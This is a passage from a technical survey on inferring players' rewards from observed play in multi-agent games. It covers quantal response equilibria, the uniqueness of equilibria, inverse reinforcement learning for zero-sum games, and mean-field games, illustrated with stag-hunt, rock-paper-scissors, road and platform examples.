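Other uniqueness results also rely on there being enough noise relative to how strongly players react to one another. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) studies players who are both risk-averse and noisy. It proves uniqueness when the game satisfies a monotonicity condition, and gives degrees of risk aversion and noise that guarantee the condition holds. *Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics in Random Networks* (2025) gives conditions that depend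 on how sparse the network is, since a player with few neighbors has fewer people to react to. *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022) uses variational inequalities to study uniqueness and applies its results to network games.

In a Markov game, the condition depends on how strongly players' long-run values respond to one another's policies, so it tightens as players become more patient. Suppose the hunters choose once and then collect the resulting payoffs in every round from then on. Their stakes grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ), and the equilibrium is unique only for β up to 2(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 that limit is 0.02, which would make play close to random if only a single round's payoffs were at stake.

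A unique Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee a unique logistic equilibrium either. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) finds several logistic equilibria in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose a player gains 0.1 by defecting against a defector and 10.1 by defecting against a cooperator. At β = 1, one equilibrium has both players cooperating with probability 0.16. In two others, one player cooperates with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.01.

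The broader claim still appears in recent work. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists "ensuring uniqueness" among the benefits of bounded rationality, although its definition of quantal response equilibrium covers the stag hunt at any β, including values at which that game has more than one such equilibrium.

### Selection in the limit of small errors

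An older result may have contributed to the confusion. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept and proved that an equilibrium always exists. They also showed that, as errors go to zero, the logistic version selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. This equilibrium is found by starting from random play at β = 0 and following the equilibrium continuously as β grows. Other equilibria may exist off this path at a given β, so the result is a rule for choosing among equilibria.

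In the hunters' game, let *x* be the value of a shared stag. If *x* is below 2, a hunter whose partner tosses a coin prefers hare at every β, so the path drops below 1/2, can never cross it again, and ends at (hare, hare). If *x* is above 2, it ends at (stag, stag). In both cases, the endpoint is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which the turn-taking process of the previous section also favors. At the true value, 2, the two equilibria tie and the path stays at 1/2 for every β. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) work out which equilibrium the rule selects in two-action coordination games generally. An analyst who assumed that the always-hare hunters had followed this path would conclude that *x* is below 2, which narrowly excludes the true value.

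Real players may not start from random play and gradually become less noisy. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulate two learners in a stag hunt where each gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. The learners begin near (stag, stag), and their noise rises for a while and then falls back to zero. At the peak the stag equilibrium vanishes, and the learners switch to hare and stay there after the noise has gone. By the logistic formula, the noisy stag equilibrium of that game exists only while β is above about 2.76. Temporarily adding noise to only one learner can also cause the switch, if the noise is strong enough. So two pairs of hunters with the same payoffs and the same measured noise may have settled on different equilibria, one on stag and one on hare, because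 their histories differ.

A designer who trains agents can add an entropy bonus and raise it until the equilibrium is unique. Leonardos and colleagues suggest doing this in zero-sum networks and then slowly lowering the noise, which leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In one of their networks, with seven players and infinitely many Nash equilibria, learners without noise ended in different places across 100 runs, while learners who all kept some noise ended in the same place. An analyst who infers what players want from a record of their play cannot change how noisy they were, so including an entropy bonus is a claim about that noise.

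### What still works without uniqueness

The inversion holds at every quantal response equilibrium, because it uses the observed ν in place of a predicted one. Each of the three equilibria at β = 3 gives a correct equation about the same payoffs:

| Observed probability of stag | What the record implies |
|---|---|
| 0.071 | 0.929*h* − 0.071*k* = 0.86 |
| 0.5 | *h* = *k* |
| 0.929 | 0.929*k* − 0.071*h* = 0.86 |

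Any two of these together give *h* = *k* = 1, the true incentives. Multiple equilibria therefore help an analyst who sees the same hunters in more than one of them and knows which records belong together. Uniqueness does not help with identification in this game. For β up to 2, the only equilibrium has each hunter choosing either animal with equal probability, and from that record the analyst can infer only that *h* = *k*. Payoffs of zero fit the record, as do payoffs with *h* = *k* = −1, under which each hunter wants to avoid the partner's animal.

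The sample guarantee also holds without uniqueness, because its proof bounds how much any equilibrium of the estimated game can be exploited. The bound counts the entropy bonus in the gain from deviating, so it doesn't measure the Nash gap itself. But prediction fails without uniqueness. Someone who recovered the true payoffs and the right β, and then trained two new hunters, could get a pair that hunts hare 93% of the time or a pair that hunts stag 93% of the time.

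The inversion depends on the logistic rule being right. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that if the distribution of players' errors is unrestricted, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behavior in any one-shot game. The 0.86 in the hunters' equation depends on the logistic form and β = 3 as much as on the record.

### One equation per action, one unknown per joint action

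Even with all of that granted, the equations are too few. In each state the record supplies one equation per own action, and one of these goes to fixing *V*, while every joint action has its own unknown payoff. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that general games don't allow the analyst to identify the reward of a joint action. The three games below give the noisy hunters exactly the same reason to choose hare 92.9% of the time:

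| Payoff to a hunter | True payoffs | Hare always better | Better to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Hare, partner hunts stag | 1 | 1 | 25.2 |
| Both hunt stag | 2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| **Average advantage of hare** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| **Pure equilibria** | both hare; both stag | both hare | one of each, either way round |

Assuming that the two hunters have the same payoffs adds nothing when their noise is also the same, because both then supply the same equation, but it does help when their noise differs. Freihaut and Ramponi's earlier preprint gives an example in which a shared stag pays 3, a shared hare pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. The players, with β = 0.5 and β = 1, choose stag with probability 0.78 and 0.89. Two different equations in two unknown payoff differences then give back about 3 and 1. The result is sensitive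 to small changes in these probabilities, though. If the first player had chosen stag 77% of the time instead of 78%, the same calculation would put the value of matching on hare at 0 instead of 1.

What the analyst can hope to identify in general is the average reward, since for a fixed opponent this is an ordinary single-agent problem. As in that problem, one record leaves one free number per state. Freihaut and Ramponi get rid of these with two opponents, ν₁ and ν₂, who induce different transitions, possibly with different discount factors. If player 1's average reward is the same against both, the two records give two expressions for it, with the unknown values *V*₁ and *V*₂. The average reward is then determined up to a constant exactly when

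$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1 .$$

The matrix has 2|*S*| columns, one for each unknown value. A common constant always remains free, so the required rank of 2|*S*| − 1 is the highest possible. Another theorem shows that the analyst can check the condition on estimated transitions, as long as they satisfy it by a wide enough margin.

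The paper presents a new opponent as easier to obtain than the new environment that single-agent theory requires. But the requirement that the average reward stay the same is demanding. It holds naturally if the opponent affects only where player 1 ends up, like a partner who opens or closes gates. In the stag hunt, the average reward for stag is twice the probability that the partner hunts it, so it changes with the partner. This violates the theorem's premise but helps the analyst, because a second partner who hunts stag with a different probability supplies a second equation in *h* and *k*, and the two equations together determine both.

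The other route is to restrict the rewards. In a linearly separable game, player 1's reward is a sum *R*_A(*s*, *a*) + *R*_B(*s*, *b*), with no interaction between the two actions. If the analyst observes two environments with different transitions and the same opponent strategy, the *R*_B part cancels, and the analyst can recover *R*_A up to a constant under the same kind of rank condition. If the opponent's strategy differs as well, one has to fix *R*_B at zero for one of the opponent's actions, and the matrix must have rank |*S*|(|*B*| + 1) − 1. (The main text of the paper prints 2|*S*|(|*B*| + 1) − 1, which is more than the number of columns. The appendix has the right figure.)

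For the hunters, this assumption gives a single answer, but the wrong one. Separability means that hare has the same advantage over stag whatever the partner does, so *k* = −*h*. The noisy record then gives *h* = 0.86 and *k* = −0.86, which is the middle game in the table. A one-shot game with separable rewards can't be a stag hunt and never has an equilibrium selection problem, because each player's best action doesn't depend on what the others do.

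## Two-player zero-sum games

The hunters can have several equilibria because each does better by matching the other. Players in a two-player zero-sum game have no such common interest. Player 1's reward is *R* and player 2's is −*R*, so one function describes both. These games can also have many equilibria, and although each player gets the same value in all of them, an analyst who assumes the wrong equilibrium can still infer the wrong payoffs.

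### Why every equilibrium has the same value

Suppose (*p*, *q*) and (*p*′, *q*′) are both Nash equilibria. Player 1 can't gain by switching from *p* to *p*′ against *q*. Player 2, who wants *R* to be small, can't gain by switching from *q*′ to *q* against *p*′. So

$$R(p,q)\;\ge\;R(p',q)\;\ge\;R(p',q').$$

Starting from the other equilibrium gives the reverse inequalities, so both equilibria have the same value *v*, called the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least *v*, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's average payoff at or below *v*.

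All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give player 1 the same expected payoff, *v*, and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If (*p*, *q*) and (*p*′, *q*′) are equilibria, then *p*′ guarantees player 1 at least *v* and *q* holds player 1 to at most *v*, so (*p*′, *q*) is also an equilibrium. The stag hunt is not zero-sum, and its two pure equilibria have different payoffs and cannot be combined in this way. In 1953, Shapley extended the minimax result to zero-sum Markov games, where each state has its own value.

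An analyst who knows the true rewards can therefore train a player toward any equilibrium, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least *v* against any opponent.

### Inferring payoffs from minimax play

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, assume that both players use minimax strategies and that the analyst knows these strategies exactly. As in the coordination method, the analyst picks the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, here with mean *r̄* and covariance Σ, among those that make the observed play π minimax. In the notation of the earlier linear programs, this is

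$$\min_r\;\tfrac12(r-\bar r)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\bar r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (B_\pi-B_{\pi\mid a_1})D_\pi r\ge0,\quad (B_{\pi\mid a_2}-B_\pi)D_\pi r\ge 0$$

for all actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. These are the two players' Nash inequalities, but now one reward vector has to satisfy both sets.

Lin, Beling and Cogill's probability model assumes that if a reward allows several minimax pairs, the players choose among them uniformly at random. They describe these pairs as countable, but any mixture of two minimax strategies is also minimax, so a reward with two pairs has a continuum of them. Each particular pair would then have probability zero, and a reward with a unique equilibrium would rank above any reward with many, however implausible the former was. They avoid the problem by assuming that every reward of interest has a unique minimax pair. The program doesn't enforce this assumption, so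 it can still return the true reward when that reward has many equilibria.

The method was tested on a simulated soccer game with 800 states, where two players move around a 4 × 5 grid and can shoot from anywhere. The analyst tries to infer each player's chance of scoring from each square. A third player, C, then uses the inferred rewards to compute a minimax strategy and plays against an opponent who knows the true rewards, in a version of the game where collisions change possession less often. In the table, "structure" means the prior includes two facts: a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position, and all other actions in a state give the same reward.

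| Prior guess about rewards | Error in scoring chances, no structure | C's wins | Error, with structure | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 0.454 | 0% | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Rough idea of where the goals are | 0.217 | 37.6% | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Exact goals, unknown scoring chances | 0.206 | 37.6% | 0.026 | 49.2% |

C's worst strategy did worse than random play, which won 22.8% of games, probably because a player who values having the ball for its own sake has little reason to shoot. The minimax guarantee holds for C only if the payoffs are right. The structure in the prior mattered more than the guess about the rewards. The estimates were also less accurate when players rarely lost the ball in collisions, because players then preferred dribbling to shooting, and the record showed only that shooting from most squares was no better than dribbling.

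In their later work on general-sum games, Lin and colleagues say that this method doesn't carry over because a minimax equilibrium is unique and a Nash equilibrium needn't be. In fact, a zero-sum game can have several minimax equilibria, all with the same value.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Few people play a complicated game at equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume only that the demonstrators are good players. For a candidate reward *R*, they compute equilibrium strategies *f*\* and *g*\* and compare them with the demonstrators' strategies *f*ᴱ and *g*ᴱ. The method then looks for the reward that minimizes

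$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[v^{f^*,g^E}(s;R)-v^{f^E,g^*}(s;R)\big].$$

The first term is player 1's payoff from playing the equilibrium strategy against the demonstrated player 2, which is at least the value of the game. The second is the demonstrated player 1's payoff against an equilibrium opponent, which is at most the value. The difference is the total payoff the two demonstrators lose through their mistakes.

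The choice of equilibrium can affect Wang and Klabjan's method, although they say that having several equilibria doesn't pose "extra issues" because the value is unique. Their objective uses the payoff of an equilibrium strategy against an imperfect player, and that payoff can depend on the equilibrium. Suppose player 1 picks top or bottom and player 2 picks left or right. Player 1 gets 1 for top against right and 0 otherwise. Player 2 should pick left, the value is 0, and both top and bottom are minimax strategies for player 1. If the demonstrated player 2 mistakenly picks right 10% of the time, the loss under the true reward is 0.1 if the solver returns top and 0 if it returns bottom. In the first case, minimizing the loss favors shrinking the payoff of 1 toward zero.

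If the reward is zero everywhere, no mistake lowers a player's payoff, so the method also needs a penalty to discourage that solution. In the test, two predators chase two prey on a 5 × 5 grid, and the predators' reward depends on the distance to the prey that is farthest from any predator. The penalty favored rewards that fall as the *average* distance grows, with a mean near zero and a fixed spread. The demonstrators followed equilibrium strategies but made random errors in 5%, 10% or 20% of each animal's moves.

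| Method | Correlation with true reward (5%, 10%, 20% errors) | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Klabjan | 0.65, 0.68, 0.66 | 10–13% | 4–9% |
| Lin, Beling and Cogill, adapted | 0.28, −0.02, 0.12 | 24–69% | about 33% |
| Reddy and colleagues, adapted | −0.31, −0.15, 0.11 | 100–200% | 39–42% |

The losses measure how much worse the learned strategies did than equilibrium play under the true reward. Wang and Klabjan had to reimplement both rival methods with neural networks because the game has 390,625 states, and this may account for some of the gap. The same algorithm computed the demonstrators' equilibrium and the equilibria inside the learning loop, so the test doesn't show what happens when these differ. More errors in the demonstrations led to smaller inferred rewards, as one would expect from an objective that penalizes mistakes in units of reward.

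### Noisy play and a rank condition

Entropy regularization does give zero-sum games a unique quantal response equilibrium, as the result of Leonardos and colleagues implies. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, use this to infer payoffs. With strategies μ and ν, and each player's first action as a reference, the logistic rule gives

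$$\sum_b\nu(b)\big[R(a,b)-R(1,b)\big]=\tfrac1\beta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},\qquad \sum_a\mu(a)\big[R(a,1)-R(a,b)\big]=\tfrac1\beta\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

The zero-sum assumption helps because both players' choices give information about the same payoff table. But if the players have *m* and *n* actions, there are only *m* + *n* − 2 equations for *mn* payoffs. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of *d* known features, *R*(*a*, *b*) = φ(*a*, *b*)·θ. The equations become *X*θ = *y*/β, where *X* contains averaged feature differences and *y* contains the log-ratios. The weights θ are unique exactly when *X* has rank *d*.

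A game can have more equations than weights and still not identify the weights. In rock-paper-scissors, let the three weights be the sizes of the three kinds of win. The two players supply four equations, but the game is symmetric, so player 2's equations repeat player 1's. If both players throw each sign a third of the time, the remaining two equations imply only that all three wins are worth the same amount, which could be zero or arbitrarily large.

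When the rank condition holds, the analyst estimates μ and ν from the observed frequencies and solves for θ by least squares. With *N* recorded rounds, the squared error of the whole payoff table is at most of order

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability 1 − δ. When the condition fails, the method returns a confidence set with every θ that satisfies ‖*X̂*θ − *ŷ*/β‖² ≤ κ and is below a size limit. With κ proportional to 1/*N* and large enough, this set contains all the weights that fit the true strategies, and its distance from the exact set shrinks as 1/√*N*. The constant in κ grows with the inverse square of the smallest action probability, so rarely used actions make the set much larger.

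In a Markov game, the method works backward from the last step. At each step, it estimates long-run values from the equations, then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get rewards. A step's reward is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. The error again shrinks as 1/√*T* for *T* recorded episodes, provided every state is visited often enough. A version that fits a parametric model of the strategies does not need this condition, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over the visited states.

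In simulated one-shot games, the payoff error fell at about the predicted rate when the rank condition held. When the condition failed, the estimated payoffs didn't converge to the true ones, although the equilibrium they implied converged to the true equilibrium. In a small Markov game with two weights per step, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in strategies from 0.0071 to 0.0024, close to the predicted factor of 3.2. The reward error fell only from 2.46 to 1.44. Matching the players' behavior is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right, even with the correct model of play.

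### Unknown rationality

Liao and colleagues assume that the analyst knows β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) tries to infer β instead. As with a single agent, only the product of β and the rewards affects behavior, so careful players with small stakes behave exactly like careless players with large ones. To separate the two, the paper assumes that the length of the weight vector θ is known, say 1. Least squares then estimates βθ, whose length is β. The answer is unique if and only if *X* has rank *d* and the players don't all choose uniformly at random.

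In simulated games with ten actions each, true β = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this method had an error of 0.124 in θ, against 0.140 for least squares with the true β. Assuming β = 1 gave an error of 0.50, and β = 0.25 gave 1.04, mostly because doubling β halves the estimated weights and halving it doubles them. The method does as well as one given the true β because it is given the scale of the rewards instead. If the assumed length of θ is wrong, the estimates of θ and 1/β are wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still right. The estimates can then still predict the same players in another zero-sum game with the same features and noise, but they can't show how rational the players are.

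### A second rock

Having several equilibria may do harm even in zero-sum games. For example, rock-paper-scissors could include a spare rock that wins and loses exactly as rock does, with a win worth 1. In every equilibrium, each player throws one of the two rocks a third of the time, split between them in any way, and the value is 0. Players who never use the spare rock, perhaps out of habit, and throw the other three signs equally often are playing one of these equilibria.

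Let *c* be the penalty a player pays the opponent for using the spare rock. Its true value is 0. Under the Nash assumption, the record shows only that *c* isn't negative. If *c* = 0, a solver that treats identical actions alike would predict that each rock appears a sixth of the time. If *c* is positive, it would predict that the original rock appears a third of the time and the spare never does. Each rock in the record is therefore twice as probable under a positive *c*, and after 20 rocks, a maximum-likelihood method using this solver favors the false payoffs by about a million to one.

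A quantal response model has the same problem at every β, because a logistic player plays identical actions equally often. The spare rock's observed frequency is zero, so its log-ratio is infinite. Liao et al. and Virk et al. exclude this case by requiring every action to have positive probability. An analyst might meet that requirement by replacing the count of zero with one, but the estimate of *c* then gets worse as the record grows.

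| Method | How it judges a candidate *c* | Inferred *c* (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Beling and Cogill | Whether the observed play is minimax | Any value from 0 up; the prior chooses |
| Wang and Klabjan | How much value the players lose | Any value from 0 up; the penalty chooses |
| Solver with an even split | How probable the record is | Any positive value |
| Quantal response, β = 3 | Log-ratio of the two rocks | 1.9 after 1,000 rounds, 4.2 after a million |

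These errors do no harm in the recorded game, because the inferred game has an equilibrium that uses ordinary rock a third of the time, and this is also an equilibrium of the true game. But if the rules change to ban ordinary rock, the spare rock should take its place. If the analyst inferred a *c* above 1, scissors now appears to beat the spare rock, so a player trained on those payoffs always throws scissors and loses every round to an opponent who throws the spare rock.

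Features that describe the two rocks identically would force *c* to be 0, but the error can then appear in another payoff. Suppose the analyst knows that the other wins are worth 1 and estimates only *w*, the value of paper's win over rock. With ordinary rock as the reference action in the equations above, least squares on the 1,000 rounds gives the correct *w* = 1. With the spare rock as the reference, every equation compares an action with one that the players never use, and the estimate is about 4.5. The equilibrium strategy for that payoff throws scissors 69% of the time. It doesn't guarantee the value of the true game, even though the rules haven't changed, because an opponent can win 0.54 per round against it by throwing rock.

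### Is the game zero-sum?

The soccer paper's companion, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), explicitly assumes that the players' rewards sum to zero for every state and joint action, and that each player knows the other's rewards. Some of the applications proposed for these methods don't fit the zero-sum assumption. Liao and colleagues mention pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Both sellers then gain at their customers' expense, which a zero-sum game between the two sellers can't represent.

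The record of a single one-shot game can't reveal the error, at least without restrictions on the payoffs. Take any two strategies that give every action some probability, and let

$$R(a,b)=\tfrac1\beta\big[\log\mu(a)-\log\nu(b)\big].$$

Substituting this into the logistic rule shows that μ and ν are the quantal response equilibrium of that zero-sum game, whatever game the players were actually playing. For the noisy hunters at β = 3, a hunter who chooses hare in the zero-sum game takes 0.86 from the partner. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are then both worth 0, so the gain from cooperation disappears.

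The always-hare record can also lead to wrong payoffs for hunter 2. If an analyst applies Lin, Beling and Cogill's program to it with a prior centered on hunter 1's true payoffs, the program returns those payoffs unchanged, because they satisfy every minimax constraint at (hare, hare). It then assigns hunter 2 the negatives, so a shared stag becomes the worst outcome for hunter 2.

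## Large populations and mean-field equilibrium

A payoff table for a crowd would be far too large to use. In the 2000s, Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Malhamé and Caines avoided this problem by introducing mean-field games, in which players are assumed to be numerous, alike and individually negligible. For example, a commuter cares how many cars are on each road but not whose they are, and one more car makes no noticeable difference. A mean-field game can still have more than one equilibrium, so an analyst inferring the players' rewards must again assume how they reached the observed one.

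### One person and the crowd

Let μₜ be the share of the population in each state at time *t*. A person in state *s* who takes action *a* gets *r*(*s*, *a*, μₜ) and moves to *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, μₜ). If everyone follows the policy π, the crowd changes by

$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s\mu_t(s)\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

Write Φ(π) for the sequence of distributions this produces, and *J*(μ, π′) for the expected total reward of one person who follows π′ while the crowd follows μ. A policy π and a crowd μ form a mean-field equilibrium if

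$$J(\mu,\pi)\ge J(\mu,\pi')\ \text{ for every policy } \pi',\qquad \mu=\Phi(\pi).$$

The first condition holds the crowd fixed, because one person can't change it. The second requires this crowd to be the one that results when everyone follows π. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that at least one equilibrium exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the crowd. They also prove that the equilibrium policy is nearly a Nash equilibrium in a game with enough players.

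The analyst usually sees the states and actions of a sample of individuals. Since everyone follows the same policy, the analyst can estimate μ by counting the sampled individuals in each state. The goal is to infer *r*, including how it depends on μ.

### Roads and platforms

Suppose drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes an hour, and a narrow road, which takes 2*x* hours when a fraction *x* of them use it. Drivers save time by switching to the narrow road when fewer than half use it and by switching away when more than half do, so the only equilibrium is an even split.

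Suppose people choose between two platforms whose value grows with the number of users. If a fraction *m* are on platform A, A is worth *m* to each of its users and B is worth 2(1 − *m*) to each of its users. When everyone is on A, a person who switches alone gets nothing, although everyone would be better off if they all switched to B.

| | Roads | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | Half on the narrow road | All on A; all on B; two thirds on A |
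| Average result | 60 minutes | 1; 2; 0.67 |
| Best split for the average person | A quarter on the narrow road | All on B |
| Average result at that split | 52.5 minutes | 2 |

Crowding hurts in the first game and helps in the second. The monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions generalizes this difference. Suppose the reward is a part that doesn't depend on the crowd plus a part *g*(*s*, μ) that does. The game is strictly monotone if, for any two different distributions,

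$$\sum_s\big(\mu(s)-\mu'(s)\big)\big(g(s,\mu)-g(s,\mu')\big)<0 .$$

In other words, places become less attractive as people move into them. If the crowd also doesn't affect transitions, only one crowd can be in equilibrium. If there were two, μ and μ′, nobody in either crowd would gain by switching to the other crowd's policy, which gives two inequalities. Adding them cancels everything except the sum above, added up over time, which would then have to be at least zero. The condition makes it negative, so there can't be two. The sum is −2(*x* − *x*′)² for the roads, which meet the condition, and +3(*m* − *m*′)² for the platforms, which don't. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) states that, with two actions and rewards that are linear in the crowd, the only equilibrium has people using both actions if each is better when everyone else takes the other.

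Monotonicity makes the equilibrium population distribution unique, but it doesn't necessarily make the policy unique or the equilibrium easy to compute. If a solver starts with everyone on the narrow road and repeatedly computes best replies, it moves everyone to the wide road, then back to the narrow one, and so on forever. Cui and Koeppl show that this kind of instability is general. If a solver always picks its best replies from a finite list of policies, the map from one population distribution to the next is either constant or discontinuous.

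Their remedy is the entropy bonus of the earlier sections, which also gives uniqueness if it is strong enough. With two actions and no built-in preference between them, their theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium when the entropy weight λ exceeds the product of two constants, one for how strongly values respond to the crowd and one for how strongly the crowd responds to the policy. For the platforms this product is 2, so λ must exceed 2, which means β must be below 0.5. This is more noise than uniqueness requires here, because the logistic formula has only one solution for every β up to about 3.1. At β = 3, that solution has 99.7% of people on B. At β = 4 there are three solutions, with 97.6%, 76.5% and 0.03% of people on A. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves a similar result for people who maximize their long-run average reward, again only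 when the entropy weight is high enough.

### The crowd as one decision-maker

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first inverse method for mean-field games. It turns the game into a single-agent problem whose state is the distribution of the whole population, whose action is the table of probabilities with which people move between states, and whose reward is the population's average reward. Any single-agent inverse method can then infer this reward.

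They present a proof that the single-agent problem and the game have the same solution, but its last step fails. In the game, each person chooses where to go while treating the future value of every place as given. The last step replaces those given values with a function of the next crowd, which the person's choice changes. An individual ignores that effect, while a controller of the whole crowd accounts for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* that the single-agent problem finds the crowd's best joint behavior, which is the team assumption on a larger scale. If the crowd is in some other equilibrium under the true reward, the method tends to find a different reward under which the observed behavior is best for the crowd as a whole.

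The road example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the analyst knows that the wide road takes an hour and sees half the drivers on each road, but doesn't know the number *c* in the narrow road's time, *cx*. If the analyst assumes that a controller assigns drivers to minimize average travel time, *cx*² + (1 − *x*), then *x* = 1/(2*c*) and the analyst infers *c* = 1. But the drivers choose for themselves, so the two roads must take equally long, and the true value is *c* = 2.

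This error is hard to detect from behavior. If roadworks lengthen the wide road to 1.2 hours, 60% of drivers will take the narrow road, and the wrong model predicts exactly that. It assumes that drivers consider the delay they cause others, and it halves the narrow road's delay, so the two mistakes cancel. They no longer cancel when a planner uses the model to improve traffic. The wrong model implies that the even split before the roadworks is ideal, but moving half of the narrow road's drivers to the wide one would have saved the average driver 7.5 minutes.

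The roads example has a unique equilibrium that isn't socially optimal, so it also contradicts a remark by Chen and colleagues that a unique equilibrium is the social optimum. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) correctly state in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* that the equilibrium and the social optimum generally differ. Uniqueness therefore doesn't justify the population-level method.

Yang and colleagues applied their method to 406 Twitter users who moved among 15 topics between 9 a.m. and midnight on 27 days. On held-out days, it predicted the final distribution of users with 58% less error than a standard time-series model. The inferred reward was highest when users were already concentrated on popular topics and tended to move toward them. Under the method's assumption, this concentration is good for the average user. But users who only want to be where the others are would behave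 the same way, even if they would all be happier on another topic.

### Letting each person answer the crowd

Chen and colleagues' 2022 method, MFIRL, changes only what the alternatives are. Writing μᴱ and πᴱ for the recorded crowd and policy, the two methods maximize over rewards

$$\text{population:}\;\; J(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_{\pi}J(\Phi(\pi),\pi),\qquad \text{individual:}\;\; J(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_{\pi}J(\mu^E,\pi).$$

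In the first objective, the crowd changes with the policy, while in the second the crowd stays as recorded and one person tries to do better. Each objective reaches its maximum, zero, when no such change improves on the recorded behavior. The second objective is the induced decision problem from the earlier section on Nash equilibrium, with the crowd in place of the other players, and it needs no assumption about which equilibrium the crowd reached.

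In its theorem, the paper describes the method as a consistent estimator of the true reward, but it proves only that the true reward is one of the solutions, given enough data. Zero reward is also a solution, as in any inverse problem that assumes exact optimality.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated games with 100 agents each. In one, firms decide whether to invest in quality, which benefits them but hurts their competitors. In another, computer owners decide whether to clean an infected machine. Cleaning also protects other owners, a benefit that a controller would consider but a selfish owner would ignore. The table shows how far behavior under the inferred reward was from behavior under the true reward after the rules changed (lower is better).

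| Game | Recorded crowd | Individual-level | Population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Nash | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware | Nash | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Nash | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus | Team-optimal | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left or right | Team-optimal | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method did much better in the first two games. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference was smaller than the spread across runs. Chen and colleagues compared the team-optimal behavior under each reward because it is more likely to be unique. The test therefore doesn't show whether the inferred rewards have the right equilibria.

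MFIRL assumes that people never make mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, drop this assumption by adding an entropy bonus. Their method, MF-AIRL, extends the single-agent adversarial method to large populations, as Yu and colleagues had extended it to small groups. They note that the equilibrium is unique only if the entropy weight is large, and they say they put uniqueness ahead of accuracy so that the recorded behavior has a single interpretation. They then set the weight to 1, arguing that the rewards can always be rescaled instead. But rescaling doesn't make an equilibrium unique. The platform game at β = 4 is the same as a game with an entropy weight of 1 and payoffs four times as large, and it still has three equilibria.

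As with the two hunters, this is more of a problem for predicting a new crowd than for inferring rewards. Computing the crowd that each candidate reward would produce is intractable, so MF-AIRL uses the recorded crowd instead, and the inference is valid at any of the three equilibria.

The current version of the paper compares all three methods on the same five games. With noisy demonstrators, MF-AIRL was closest to the true behavior in every game after a change in the rules. In the investment game its deviation was 0.24, compared with 0.78 for MFIRL and 1.06 for the population-level method. With error-free demonstrators, MFIRL was slightly better in all five games. MF-AIRL and MFIRL therefore each did best with the kind of demonstrator they assume. The tests measured the best reply to the true crowd, so they also don't show where a new crowd would settle.

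Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, likewise assume that the recorded policy and distribution form an equilibrium in which nobody gains by deviating alone. They study populations whose distribution stays constant over time. Their earlier maximum causal entropy method required the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, but the kernel version allows a richer class of rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces discounted rewards with average rewards.

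### A crowd on the worse platform

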